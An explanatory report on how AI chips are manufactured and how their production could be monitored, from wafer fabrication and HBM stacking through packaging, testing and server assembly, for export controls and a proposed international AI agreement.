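# Monitoring AI Chip Production: Memory, Logic Dies, Packaging, Testing and Server Assembly

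## How an AI chip is made, and what monitoring its production would be for

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running artificial intelligence models. It usually holds one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the logic dies and feeds them data quickly. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips; Google, Amazon and AMD are the other large American designers. None of the four owns the plants that make its chips. A chain of specialist manufacturers makes them, and at most stages a handful of companies do nearly all the work.

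Monitoring AI chip production means counting wafers, memory stacks, packaged chips or servers at the plants that make them, and recording where each item goes next. Governments could use the results to enforce export controls or to check that parties to an agreement on AI are complying with it.

### From two wafers to one chip

Production starts in two places at once. The logic die begins as a wafer, a blank disc of silicon 12 inches across. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates almost all advanced logic, puts the wafer through hundreds of processing and lithography steps that build up transistors layer by layer. Nvidia showed the sequence for its Blackwell chip in a film at its May 2025 keynote, transcribed in *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025). The wafer leaves the fab (a plant that makes dies on wafers) carrying dozens of identical dies, still joined together.

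Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the memory on its own wafers, cuts out the dies and stacks them. A finished HBM stack has 8 or 12 memory dies on top of a base die, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*.

Technicians test the logic wafer, cut it into dies and separate the working dies from the scrap. The share that works is called the yield. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI chip output, puts it at 50 to 85 percent for advanced logic, with lower yields for larger dies.

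Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the memory. Most leading AI chips use TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Nvidia's film also credits SPIL and Amkor with this work; both are OSAT companies, which package and test chips for others. The film shows 32 Blackwell dies and 128 HBM stacks going onto one interposer wafer. Each Blackwell chip takes two dies and eight stacks, according to the trade outlet I-Connect007, so one interposer wafer gives 16 chips before losses. When I-Connect007 reported on the dies TSMC made in Arizona, they still had to be shipped to Taiwan for this step because all of TSMC's CoWoS lines were there.

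The packaged chip then goes to final test. According to the film, the Taiwanese testing company KYEC does this for Blackwell, running each chip in an oven at 125 degrees Celsius for several hours. A chip that passes is a finished product, small enough to hold in one hand.

The chips go onto circuit boards, and at Foxconn robots place more than 10,000 components on each board. Wistron does similar work at a plant in Texas, which NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth* describes as scaling up during 2026 to tens of thousands of boards a month. Workers fit the boards into trays and the trays into a rack. A Blackwell rack has 72 chips and 1.2 million components, and weighs 1,800 kilograms. Many more firms are involved in this step than in any earlier one. NVIDIA (2026) counts over 350 factories in 30 countries in the supply chain for Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor. Finally, a data centre operator installs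 the rack, connecting it to power, cooling and the network.

### How long it takes

Epoch AI has published two lead times for logic dies. It first dated fabrication to about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Its later method uses 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, counted from the completed wafer because it relies on TSMC's revenue from wafers already shipped. The later figure is the better one to use, but the total time to make a chip also includes the months the wafer spends in the fab.

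The evidence for those months is looser. ECIA, an electronic components trade association, says manufacturing cycles average 12 weeks and exceed six months for complex products. It also says fab time rises with process complexity, which puts AI logic towards the slow end. The market research firm TrendForce, cited in I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, said memory takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging.

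| Step | What exists afterwards | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer fabrication | Uncut wafer with dozens of dies | Probably three months or more |
| HBM fabrication and stacking (in parallel) | Memory stack | More than six months |
| Wafer test and cutting | Sorted, working logic dies | 1–4 weeks |
| Advanced packaging, final assembly and final test | Finished AI chip | About 8 weeks |
| Board and server assembly | Server or full rack | Hours of handling; weeks or more with waiting and testing |
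| Installation | Chips running in a data centre | Depends on the site |

Memory is therefore probably the slower of the two branches. If TrendForce's two quarters end with a finished stack, adding eight weeks for packaging and test gives at least 34 weeks, or roughly eight months. The one real case for comparison is the H20, a chip with reduced performance that the United States let Nvidia resume selling to China in July 2025. Evertiq's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to China demand* (2025) reported that restarting the supply chain would take nine months. That is consistent with the estimate, though a restart also involves booking capacity that other products have taken over.

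The time between chip and server is harder to estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that assembly work which took two hours on a Grace Blackwell rack now takes five minutes, according to CRN's *Jensen Huang Uses Computex 2026 To Showcase Nvidia’s Next AI*. But DigiTimes expected output of the new Rubin chips to ramp up by the end of June 2026 and mass production of full systems only by the end of September. That lag is between two production ramps for a new product, and an individual chip in a mature product line may wait much less.

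Finished chips can also sit in a warehouse. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200 chips at the end of 2025, and assumes most of them had been complete for months. A monitor that tracked only sales or servers would have missed them.

### Three purposes

A government enforcing export controls, as the United States does through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), needs to know each chip's model and who ends up with it. The total number of chips in the world hardly matters for this purpose. In March 2026, Nvidia could sell the H200 to China under conditions, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, while its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia says restarting production of China-bound chips*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had licences for many Chinese customers (Axios,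 *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China*, 2026). The H200 and Blackwell are made with closely related TSMC processes, so counting wafers at the fab would not show which chips may be sold to China.

Verifying an international agreement is more demanding. Each party has to satisfy the others that no significant number of chips is missing, and the suspect may be a government that controls the plants, the customs records and the police. The most detailed draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. It would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips). The 16 Blackwell chips from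 one interposer wafer would exceed that threshold, because each is faster than an H100. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could process 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025. Losing one wafer would not be a catastrophe, since by the draft's arithmetic 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a training run of the size it bans outright. But repeated losses would add up, and the parties would have to agree on how much they could tolerate in a year.

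Estimating the world's computing capacity requires much less detailed data, with no need for serial numbers or access to any plant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) offers such estimates to researchers, policymakers and the public, using a method simple enough to follow by hand. TSMC reported $10.08 billion in revenue from 5-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At about $17,500 a wafer, that is 576,000 wafers, and if TSMC has 90 percent of the market, the world total is about 640,000. For 3-nanometre wafers, Epoch AI's results for 2025 were 4 to 13 percent above those of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

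A 4 percent discrepancy is acceptable for forecasting but far too large for verification. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold roughly 680,000 H200s in the last quarter of 2024, so a discrepancy of that size would be about 27,000 chips.

### Four violations

The ways of cheating differ in where they leave evidence.

- A hidden plant makes chips or their components without declaring itself to the monitoring body. Inspectors at known plants will never see its output. Secrecy has to hold during construction too, which for a new fab takes 18 to 24 months on average according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022).
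- Under-reported output happens at a plant the monitors already know. Extra production runs are one method and false scrap figures are another. If 70 of every 100 dies work and the plant reports 60, it gains one unreported die for every six it declares.
- Diversion begins after honest reporting. The plant declares the chip correctly, and someone then moves it to an unauthorised user or place.
- A misdescribed chip appears in the records as something it is not, such as a banned model under the name of a permitted one, or an AI chip listed as an ordinary processor.

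A hidden plant and under-reporting are both forms of undeclared production, and they would distort an estimate of world computing capacity. Diversion would barely affect that estimate, since a smuggled chip computes as well as a legal one. For export controls, diversion and misdescription matter more. An international agreement has to deal with all four problems.

Misdescription is the hardest to judge in the abstract. Scher and colleagues write that a chip's function and capabilities are difficult to discern from outside, but also that AI chips are easy to tell from, say, smartphone chips, because they have large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. Both statements can be true if inspectors are able to look inside the package or check the design files. An inspector who sees only sealed boxes would find it much harder to identify the chips. HBM also does little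 to distinguish one AI chip from another, and export controls depend on that distinction.

### Article VI of the MIRI draft

The MIRI text, published in November 2025, is a proposal. No agreement of this kind is in force, and the text states that the political will for one does not yet exist. It is still a useful worked example because its Article VI sets out what production monitoring would have to achieve.

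Monitoring chip production would support a coalition, led by the United States and China, that halts progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under Article VI, a technical body called the CTB coordinates the monitoring of chip plants and key inputs to production. The article covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fabrication, logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. The accompanying notes add EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced wafers and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Monitoring starts at fabrication, and each new chip is tracked from then on, through sale and transfer, until it is installed in a declared facility. The article also aims to prevent unmonitored supply chains, which is the hidden-plant problem.

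Article V covers chips once they are in place. Each party keeps a register of its clusters with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and updates it at least every 90 days. It gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the CTB can demand a chain of custody, a record of who held each item. Broken chips count as working ones until the CTB has certified their destruction, so a party cannot remove a chip from its count and keep it. A register updated every 90 days would be too slow to track production. On Epoch AI's later figure, a finished chip is sold about 70 days after its wafer is completed, so a chip could go from completed wafer to sale between two updates.

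If tracking is not feasible or not in place at a plant, paragraph 2 halts production of AI chips there until the CTB declares the arrangements acceptable. The paragraph does not specify what happens to wafers and stacks already in the line, which could be several months' worth of chips.

Paragraph 7, which is optional, lets the coalition's Executive Council cap the total number of AI chips made each year at a level that allows for replacing old chips and for modest growth. The cap is meant to guard against breakout, in which a country builds up a large stock of chips, leaves the agreement and races to superintelligence before others can stop it. The draft is stricter about manufacturing equipment than about chips for the same reason. Sales of chips between parties carry a presumption of approval, while every sale of equipment needs the Executive Council's consensus, on the reasoning that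 a production line goes on making new chips for much longer than the few years a chip is useful.

The draft leaves much of its practical content to an annex that has not been written, including the definitions of an AI chip and an AI chip production facility, and the monitoring methods.

The notes include a cruder fallback if monitoring proves infeasible, which is to ban the production of any new AI chips. A ban would leave fewer chips to divert, but it would also prevent everything useful the new chips could have done. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the plants had closed or were making only other kinds of chip.

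## What makes a production stage worth monitoring

Scher and colleagues started from existing bottlenecks in the supply chain when they listed stages to monitor. Bottlenecks are easy to find because buyers complain about them, but a shortage at a stage does not mean a government could get a reliable count there.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four properties that make hardware easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people: hardware is detectable, its owner can keep others from using it, its capacity is measurable, and few companies supply it. These properties explain why a government would monitor chips, but choosing which production stages to monitor requires narrower criteria.

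### Six criteria

- Necessity is whether anyone can make an AI chip without the stage. It applies to the step and not to one company's version of it. Today's leading chips need advanced packaging, but they do not all need CoWoS: Amazon's and Google's chips are starting to use EMIB, a rival process from Intel, according to Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*.
- Concentration is how few plants carry out the stage. A necessary stage can still be widely spread. Every AI chip has to go onto a circuit board, for instance, and many firms can do that work.
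- Specificity is the share of the stage's output that goes into AI chips. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so concentration could hardly be higher, but chipmakers also use those machines for smartphone processors.
- Countability is whether the stage produces discrete units that an inspector can count and match to a record. A packaged chip qualifies. A gas or a roll of cloth does not.
- Warning time is how long inspectors have between the stage and the moment someone could use the chip. On Epoch AI's figures, a discrepancy found when a logic wafer is complete leaves about 10 weeks before the chip's sale, and one found at the start of packaging leaves about eight.
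- Intrusiveness is how much of a company's confidential information inspectors have to see. Counting boxes at a gate reveals little beyond shipping volumes. Checking that a die matches its declared design is far more sensitive, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest leaving it to a small group of experts from each country under strict information security.

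These criteria often conflict. Finished chips are easy to count and hard to mistake for phone components, but they may be about to leave the plant. Inspecting wafers earlier in production gives more warning, but inspectors may need the design files to identify the chips on them.

How much each property matters also depends on the purpose of monitoring. Export control officials need to identify individual units, so countability matters most to them. Parties to an agreement would worry more about necessity and concentration, because a rival government might try to build a production route that bypasses the inspectors. High specificity is most useful for estimating world computing capacity, because it lets an analyst work from a market total.

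### A bottleneck can be a poor place to count

T-Glass is a glass fibre cloth valued in advanced chip packages because it barely expands with heat. Its Japanese maker, Nittobo, plans to spend another 20 billion yen (about $127 million) to raise capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, but supply is still short (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, the two largest suppliers of high-end cloth, cannot meet demand, and the shortage will probably last until the end of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*).

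The cloth therefore does well on concentration and, for now, on necessity. It does badly on specificity, because packages for other kinds of chip also use it, and worse on countability. A square metre yields a hundred pieces 10 centimetres across. Even if each package took several layers, a few square metres written off as scrap would be enough for dozens of chips. No serial number would link the cloth to any of them. Scher and Thiergart also think raw materials in general may not be specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

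ABF substrates, the layered bases on which chip packages sit, have a similar problem. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, attributes the shortage to demand for ordinary processors and custom chips as well as for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) for AI. Substrates can at least be counted individually, but a monitor would learn little about AI chips from a count of all substrates.

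The main bottleneck also changes over time. Epoch AI places the tightest constraint in packaging from late 2024 to early 2025 and in memory after that. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers the main limit and the CoWoS shortage to be easing. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply six months later. An inspectorate that followed the shortages would have moved its staff every year, even though a CoWoS line was equally informative throughout.

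Cost is also a poor guide to which stages are worth monitoring. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies made up only 13 percent of spending on AI chip components in the last quarter of 2025, while memory made up 63 percent, but an AI chip cannot compute without its logic die.

A shortage helps monitors in one respect. When customers are waiting for every unit, a plant that secretly supplies someone else has to leave one of them short, which gives that customer a reason to ask questions.

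### How much of each component goes into AI chips

Specificity is the criterion with the best public data. Epoch AI has estimated what share of the world's supply of three components went to the four largest American AI chip designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Component | Earlier estimate for 2025 | Later estimate for 2025 | Quarterly pattern in the later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | Over 90% | About 90% | 64–68% through 2024; 92% and then 97% in the last two quarters of 2025 |
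| CoWoS capacity | Over 90% | About 87% | 98–99% around the turn of 2025, then 83–86% |
| Advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nanometres) | About 12% | About 10% | Less than packaging or memory throughout |

The method divides demand by supply. To estimate demand, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips each designer sold by the number of components in each chip, with an allowance for units that fail. It adds unsold chips, including 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s stranded by American export restrictions in April 2025. It then assigns the components to the quarter when a plant probably used them.

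The logic supply figures are based on TSMC's revenue, as described earlier. For CoWoS, Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end capacity figures. For HBM, it divides a supplier's revenue by that supplier's estimated market share.

The earlier and later results differ mainly because they cover different periods. For its earlier estimate, Epoch AI matched chips shipped in 2025 with logic wafers made about 16 weeks before, from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. Plants made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers then. In the later data, the 2025 total is about 3.8 million. Twelve percent of the smaller total is about 400,000 wafers, which is 10.5 percent of the larger one.

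The same thing happened with CoWoS. Epoch AI's later figures imply a supply of about 645,000 packaging wafers in 2025, against 580,000 to 625,000 before. An 87 percent share of the later supply is about 561,000 wafers, which is 90 to 97 percent of the earlier supply. Epoch AI also changed how it treats unfinished stock, but the change of period is large enough to explain both gaps.

Epoch AI's announcement gives a logic share of about 11 percent for 2024 and 2025, while its methodology gives 7.1 percent for 2024 and about 10 percent for 2025. This inconsistency hardly matters for monitoring, because on any of these figures roughly nine in ten advanced wafers went to something other than the four designers' AI chips.

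The 97 percent figure for memory deserves more caution. It depends on counting Nvidia's year-end stock of unfinished chips in the last quarter of 2025, but the balance sheet is dated 26 January 2026 and so includes almost four weeks of later production. Epoch AI considers the annual totals more reliable than the figures for any single quarter.

The four designers' share is also an imperfect measure of specificity, because Epoch AI does not track Huawei, Cambricon, Microsoft or Meta, all of which design AI chips. In the last quarter of 2024, 36 percent of HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion, went to buyers outside the four or stayed unexplained. Much of it was probably for AI, because Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect. The unexplained share fell to 15 percent in the next quarter. The rise in the four designers' share from two-thirds to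 nearly all of the supply therefore mostly reflects a change in who was buying HBM, since plants were making it almost exclusively for AI in both years.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components Documentation* covers nothing after 2025, and its logic data is already out of date because the main AI chips, including Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3, are moving to 3 nanometres in 2026. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These estimates are not comparable with Epoch AI's 10 percent because they leave out the 5-nanometre family and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers.

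TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) puts TSMC's capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the second quarter, or about 2 million a year. AI's 60 percent share would be 1.2 million wafers. If 5-nanometre output stays near its 2025 level of 2.4 million, AI would take roughly a quarter of the combined supply, before counting Blackwell chips, which still use the 5-nanometre family.

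TSMC's results are consistent with a rise but don't show how large it is. High-performance computing brought in 68 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese-language report *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), but that category also includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers. Even so, counts of 3-nanometre wafers are becoming much more informative about AI than they were in 2025.

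### The case for feasibility

Scher and colleagues argue that the supply chain is narrow and specialised enough to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach the same conclusion, also from its concentration. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A few plants make the essential parts of AI chips.
2. The monitoring body knows where those plants are.
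3. Inspectors can tell AI chips from other chips.
4. Once inspectors have recorded a chip, they can follow it until a data centre installs it.

If all four hold, every new AI chip passes an inspector and ends up in a known place. The argument does not cover the roughly 20 million AI chips that already exist. It is also purely technical, since Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

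There is good evidence that few companies are involved, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. But inspectors visit individual plants, and the number of plants is growing. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report on TSMC's October results, the company plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, and is considering Texas as well as Arizona. Packaging is also spreading to other firms. For example, Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200s for China.

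Even so, monitoring a few dozen sites would not be an unusual burden. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, as Scher and colleagues point out. A single important plant in a country that refuses inspectors would weaken the premise more than 20 new plants in countries that accept them. Testing the premise would require a list of the sites that together provide, say, 95 percent of each stage's output, along with the government responsible for each site. Epoch AI's data cannot provide this list because they are organized by designer and component.

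Hidden plants are a more serious worry in the long run. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex. The complexity matters more than the volume, since 10,000 single-die chips take about 330 wafers at 30 working dies a wafer, and the industry makes hundreds of thousands of wafers each quarter. The number of chips a violator needs is also falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. A small plant with old equipment and very low yields might eventually be enough, especially in a country with its own chip industry, such as China.

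Koopmanschap and Barten accept that covert fabs become feasible as the threshold falls, but argue that a hidden cluster of existing chips would by then be even harder to find than a hidden fab, so hidden clusters would defeat the agreement first. That is plausible but offers little reassurance about production. An engineering estimate of the smallest workable fab would be better evidence. It should cover fabs without EUV machines, since some analysts think older machines could make high-end chips, though with a large loss of efficiency. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes surveillance for new fab construction among its measures. Governments could test that surveillance on fabs whose construction dates they already know.

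Whether inspectors can recognise an AI chip depends partly on the production stage. Large HBM stacks help identify one after packaging, but a bare logic die has none, and some AI chips don't use HBM at all. Inspectors also need a definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria in American export controls, which consider total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. Officials have already had to revise those criteria once. Designers can design a chip to fall just below the limits, and buyers might pool gaming processors that the criteria don't cover.

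A blind trial would show how often inspectors misidentify AI chips. Engineers could give them a mixture of AI chips, gaming processors, network chips and server processors, including some designed to mislead, and record the errors with and without access to design files. Testing the definition of an AI chip would require separate evidence of how much AI training a group could do with chips just outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer processors out of their analysis, so their favourable verdict does not cover AI training on those chips.

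The premise that chips stay tracked has the least support. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a named company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI used public information and could not demand records, so a proper chain of custody should do much better. But the figures show how little today's commercial records would help a new monitoring body. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers are not secure against a determined adversary, and estimate that more secure chip identities would take one to three years.

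To measure the losses directly, a manufacturer could run a pilot that tracks one product line from final test to installation while a separate team tries to remove chips, swap them or copy their identities. The useful results would be the share of removals that inspectors detected and how long detection took. A system that detected every missing pallet but not a missing box of 16 chips might satisfy an export control agency, but it would miss a quantity that matters under the MIRI draft.

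## Logic die fabrication

The fab is the first place where an inspector could count future AI chips. Its operator already keeps most of the necessary records, because it has to know which batch of wafers is on which machine at every step.

Some of these records, such as those for the masks and the design file, are specific to one chip design. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, which a lithography machine projects onto the wafer. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and the set works only for that design. The mask maker works from the design file, which is the customer's complete layout of the die. Other records, such as the process node (the generation of manufacturing process), describe the plant's output in general.

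| Record | What it would show a monitor | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | How much silicon enters the line | How many wafers will survive |
| Process node | Whether the wafers could carry competitive AI chips | Whether they do |
| Mask set | Which design each batch carries | Who will use the chips |
| Die size | How many dies fit on a wafer | How many will work |
| Design file | What kind of circuits the die has | The final speed and any disabled features |
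| Wafers shipped | How many leave, and for what address | Where they go afterwards |

The number of wafers started should equal the number shipped, scrapped and still in production. By Epoch AI's estimates, TSMC shipped about 290,000 wafers a month from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes in 2025. If each wafer spent three months in the fab, roughly 860,000 were in production at any time, and an inspector comparing monthly totals could easily overlook a few hundred missing wafers. Tracking each batch by its number would reveal much smaller losses, because the inspector could see when a batch didn't appear on schedule.

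### From wafers to candidate dies

A candidate die is a complete die on a finished wafer that nobody has tested yet. A common approximation for the number on each wafer is

N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where d is the usable diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second removes the incomplete dies around the edge.

Epoch AI assumes that 3 millimetres are lost at the edge of a 300-millimetre wafer, so d is 294 millimetres. The Ascend 910C, the Chinese company Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, uses two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. The formula gives 77 candidate dies of that size per wafer. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and the same wafer would hold 137 of them. Estimating the number of dies from a wafer count without knowing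 the die size could therefore give an error of almost a factor of two.

A particle or a slight misalignment can ruin a die without leaving a mark that an inspector would see. The manufacturer finds out only when probes touch the die's contacts and run electrical tests. At yields of 50 to 85 percent, 77 candidate dies would produce 38 to 65 working ones.

Whether a die counts as working also depends on what the designer wants to sell. Nvidia builds spare circuits into its chips so that it can still use many dies with defects, as Allen (2025) explained to a committee of the US House of Representatives in *DeepSeek*. A die that fails the tests for the top model may still be sold as a cheaper one.

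The number of candidate dies is still useful as an upper limit on output, since a plant cannot ship more working dies than it printed. A monitor could hold the plant responsible for every candidate die and require it to account for those that failed.

### Telling AI wafers from the rest

Counting at the fab is difficult mainly because most advanced wafers become processors for phones and computers, or networking chips. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon use for all their AI chips.

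A cheat could hide many AI wafers among these other wafers, which numbered about 3.4 million in 2025. If 1 percent had been AI wafers declared as something else, those 34,000 wafers would have yielded about a million working dies, at 30 per wafer. Inspectors who checked only the batches a plant had declared as AI chips would have missed all of these wafers.

AI chips and phone processors are easy to tell apart, even as bare dies. An AI die is large and repetitive, while a phone processor is several times smaller and combines many different kinds of circuit. Inspectors could examine each design once, register its mask set, and then count batches by mask set instead of studying every wafer. To check for false labels, they could pull a wafer at random from a batch of supposed phone chips and compare its pattern with the registered design.

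Die size distinguishes AI dies well from phone chips, but less well from server processors and networking chips, some of which are just as large. A rule based on die size alone would also be easy to avoid, because a designer can divide a chip into smaller dies and join them in the package. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's move from 665 to 400 square millimetres was probably meant to improve yield, but it would also have helped Huawei avoid such a rule. Inspectors would need the layout as well as the dimensions, and layouts are among chip designers' most closely guarded secrets.

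### Shavit's proposal

The idea of counting chips at the fab to verify rules on AI goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to check that nobody has used a large number of chips for a forbidden training run. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of an owner's chips. The sample is informative only if the inspectors know about every chip the owner has, because the owner could otherwise keep the offending chips out of the pool being sampled.

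Shavit therefore wanted a directory of all such chips and their owners, and the fab was where it would begin:

1. An international consortium of governments monitors the production lines at every high-end fab. As a possible method, Shavit mentions continuous video of key machines, borrowed from the oversight of nuclear fuel production.
2. Wafers, and later the separate dies, travel to cutting and packaging under a chain of custody. If any go missing, the most recent holder is responsible.
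3. When a finished chip reaches its final owner, its unique identity goes into the directory under that owner's name.
4. Owners report resales and damaged chips, and the random inspections also test whether the directory is accurate.

In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the range Shavit considered efficient for AI training. Shavit therefore thought it might be relatively straightforward to determine how many cutting-edge AI chips the world produced. Cutting and packaging took place at more sites, so Shavit's plan depends on a chain of custody after the fab.

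The proposal's directory would not include chips already in circulation, so inspectors could not reliably detect training runs small enough to use only those chips. This weakness has grown since Shavit was writing, when companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. There are now about 20 million.

The other weakness is that the count is complete only if the consortium knows about every fab. Shavit made this an explicit condition and suggested that countries could detect each other's new fabs through the supply chain for lithography equipment.

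### Tracking lithography machines

Such tracking would be fairly simple in outline for EUV machines, since ASML could report the serial number, buyer and destination of each one. Inspectors would confirm that the machine had arrived, and its owner would have to give notice before moving it.

Servicing would provide a second source of evidence. ASML's engineers install and maintain these machines, which need replacement parts throughout their lives. An order for parts from an address with no registered machine would be an obvious warning, as would heavy use of parts at a plant that claimed its machines were idle. ASML could find out from its service records how closely parts orders follow output.

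A machine's exposure log would be a more direct check on production. If a process prints 20 layers with EUV and a plant's machines log 2 million wafer exposures in a month, the plant has processed about 100,000 wafers, regardless of the number in its production records. The log does not distinguish wafers for AI chips from others, but it would put an upper limit on how many undeclared wafers of any kind the plant could have made.

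All of this is much less useful for deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older generation. DUV light has a longer wavelength, so a plant has to expose some layers several times to get the finest patterns, which takes longer and lowers yield. DUV machines can still make AI chips. According to Allen, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has produced 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, although nobody has ever exported an EUV machine to China. Even a perfect register of EUV machines would not have revealed this production.

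Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, say ASML's NXT:1980 DUV machine is fully capable of making 7-nanometre-class logic. They think it could probably make more advanced chips if someone subsidised the slow output and low yields. In September 2025, ASML could still sell it to China, including to some of SMIC's plants.

A register could include DUV machines too, but chipmakers around the world use them for ordinary chips, so a sale would rarely be suspicious in itself. Sales records also go out of date. Industry sources told Allen that two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought American etching, deposition and inspection tools after assuring the sellers that they would only make chips less advanced than 14 nanometres. They had too few customers to use all of the tools, and SMIC acquired the surplus for its 7-nanometre plant in a deal completed in early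 2025. A shortage of these tools, rather than of lithography machines, had been holding back SMIC's expansion.

Tracking lithography sales is a good way to find new fabs that depend on EUV. But to find a 7-nanometre fab, inspectors would have to verify the current locations of several kinds of tool, years after they were sold.

### The Sophgo case

The best real test of monitoring at the fab is a case in which TSMC knew exactly how many wafers it had made but did not prevent their diversion. The United States has barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September of that year. But in 2023 and 2024, TSMC made AI dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. Those dies matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip.

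Estimates of the number vary:

- Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put it at nearly 3 million and thought that the dies had probably ended up with Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report.
- Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, give 2.9 million dies, from about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers.
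- US officials spoke of more than 2 million to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* relates.

The officials' figure is a minimum, so it does not contradict the other two. The estimate of 2.9 million is also consistent with the reported price. Sophgo would have needed roughly 45,000 to 75,000 wafers at 38 to 65 working dies per wafer, which implies a price of $6,500 to $11,000 per wafer. That price is plausible for an older process, given that Epoch AI estimates $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer. Patel and colleagues calculate that the dies were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. Those chips would use exactly 2.9 million dies, so the calculation leaves no allowance for dies lost in packaging.

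A monitor at TSMC could have replaced these estimates with an exact wafer count. But comparing wafer starts, scrap and shipments would not have revealed the diversion, because no wafers were missing. TSMC made them openly for a paying customer and shipped them as ordered.

Commentators disagree about what TSMC should have noticed. heise online's *Surprise* argues that no company could order chips from TSMC without TSMC realising what it was making. According to Claims Journal, Heim criticised TSMC for making the chip for a company headquartered in China, because the design was evidently for AI and the chips might be diverted to Huawei.

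TSMC says in its annual report for 2025 that its place in the supply chain limits what it can see of the final product and user, and that a foundry may be unable to verify the performance characteristics on which export controls often depend. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* agrees that fabs found it very hard to detect customers' false statements about performance, though one of its two authors is a former TSMC lawyer.

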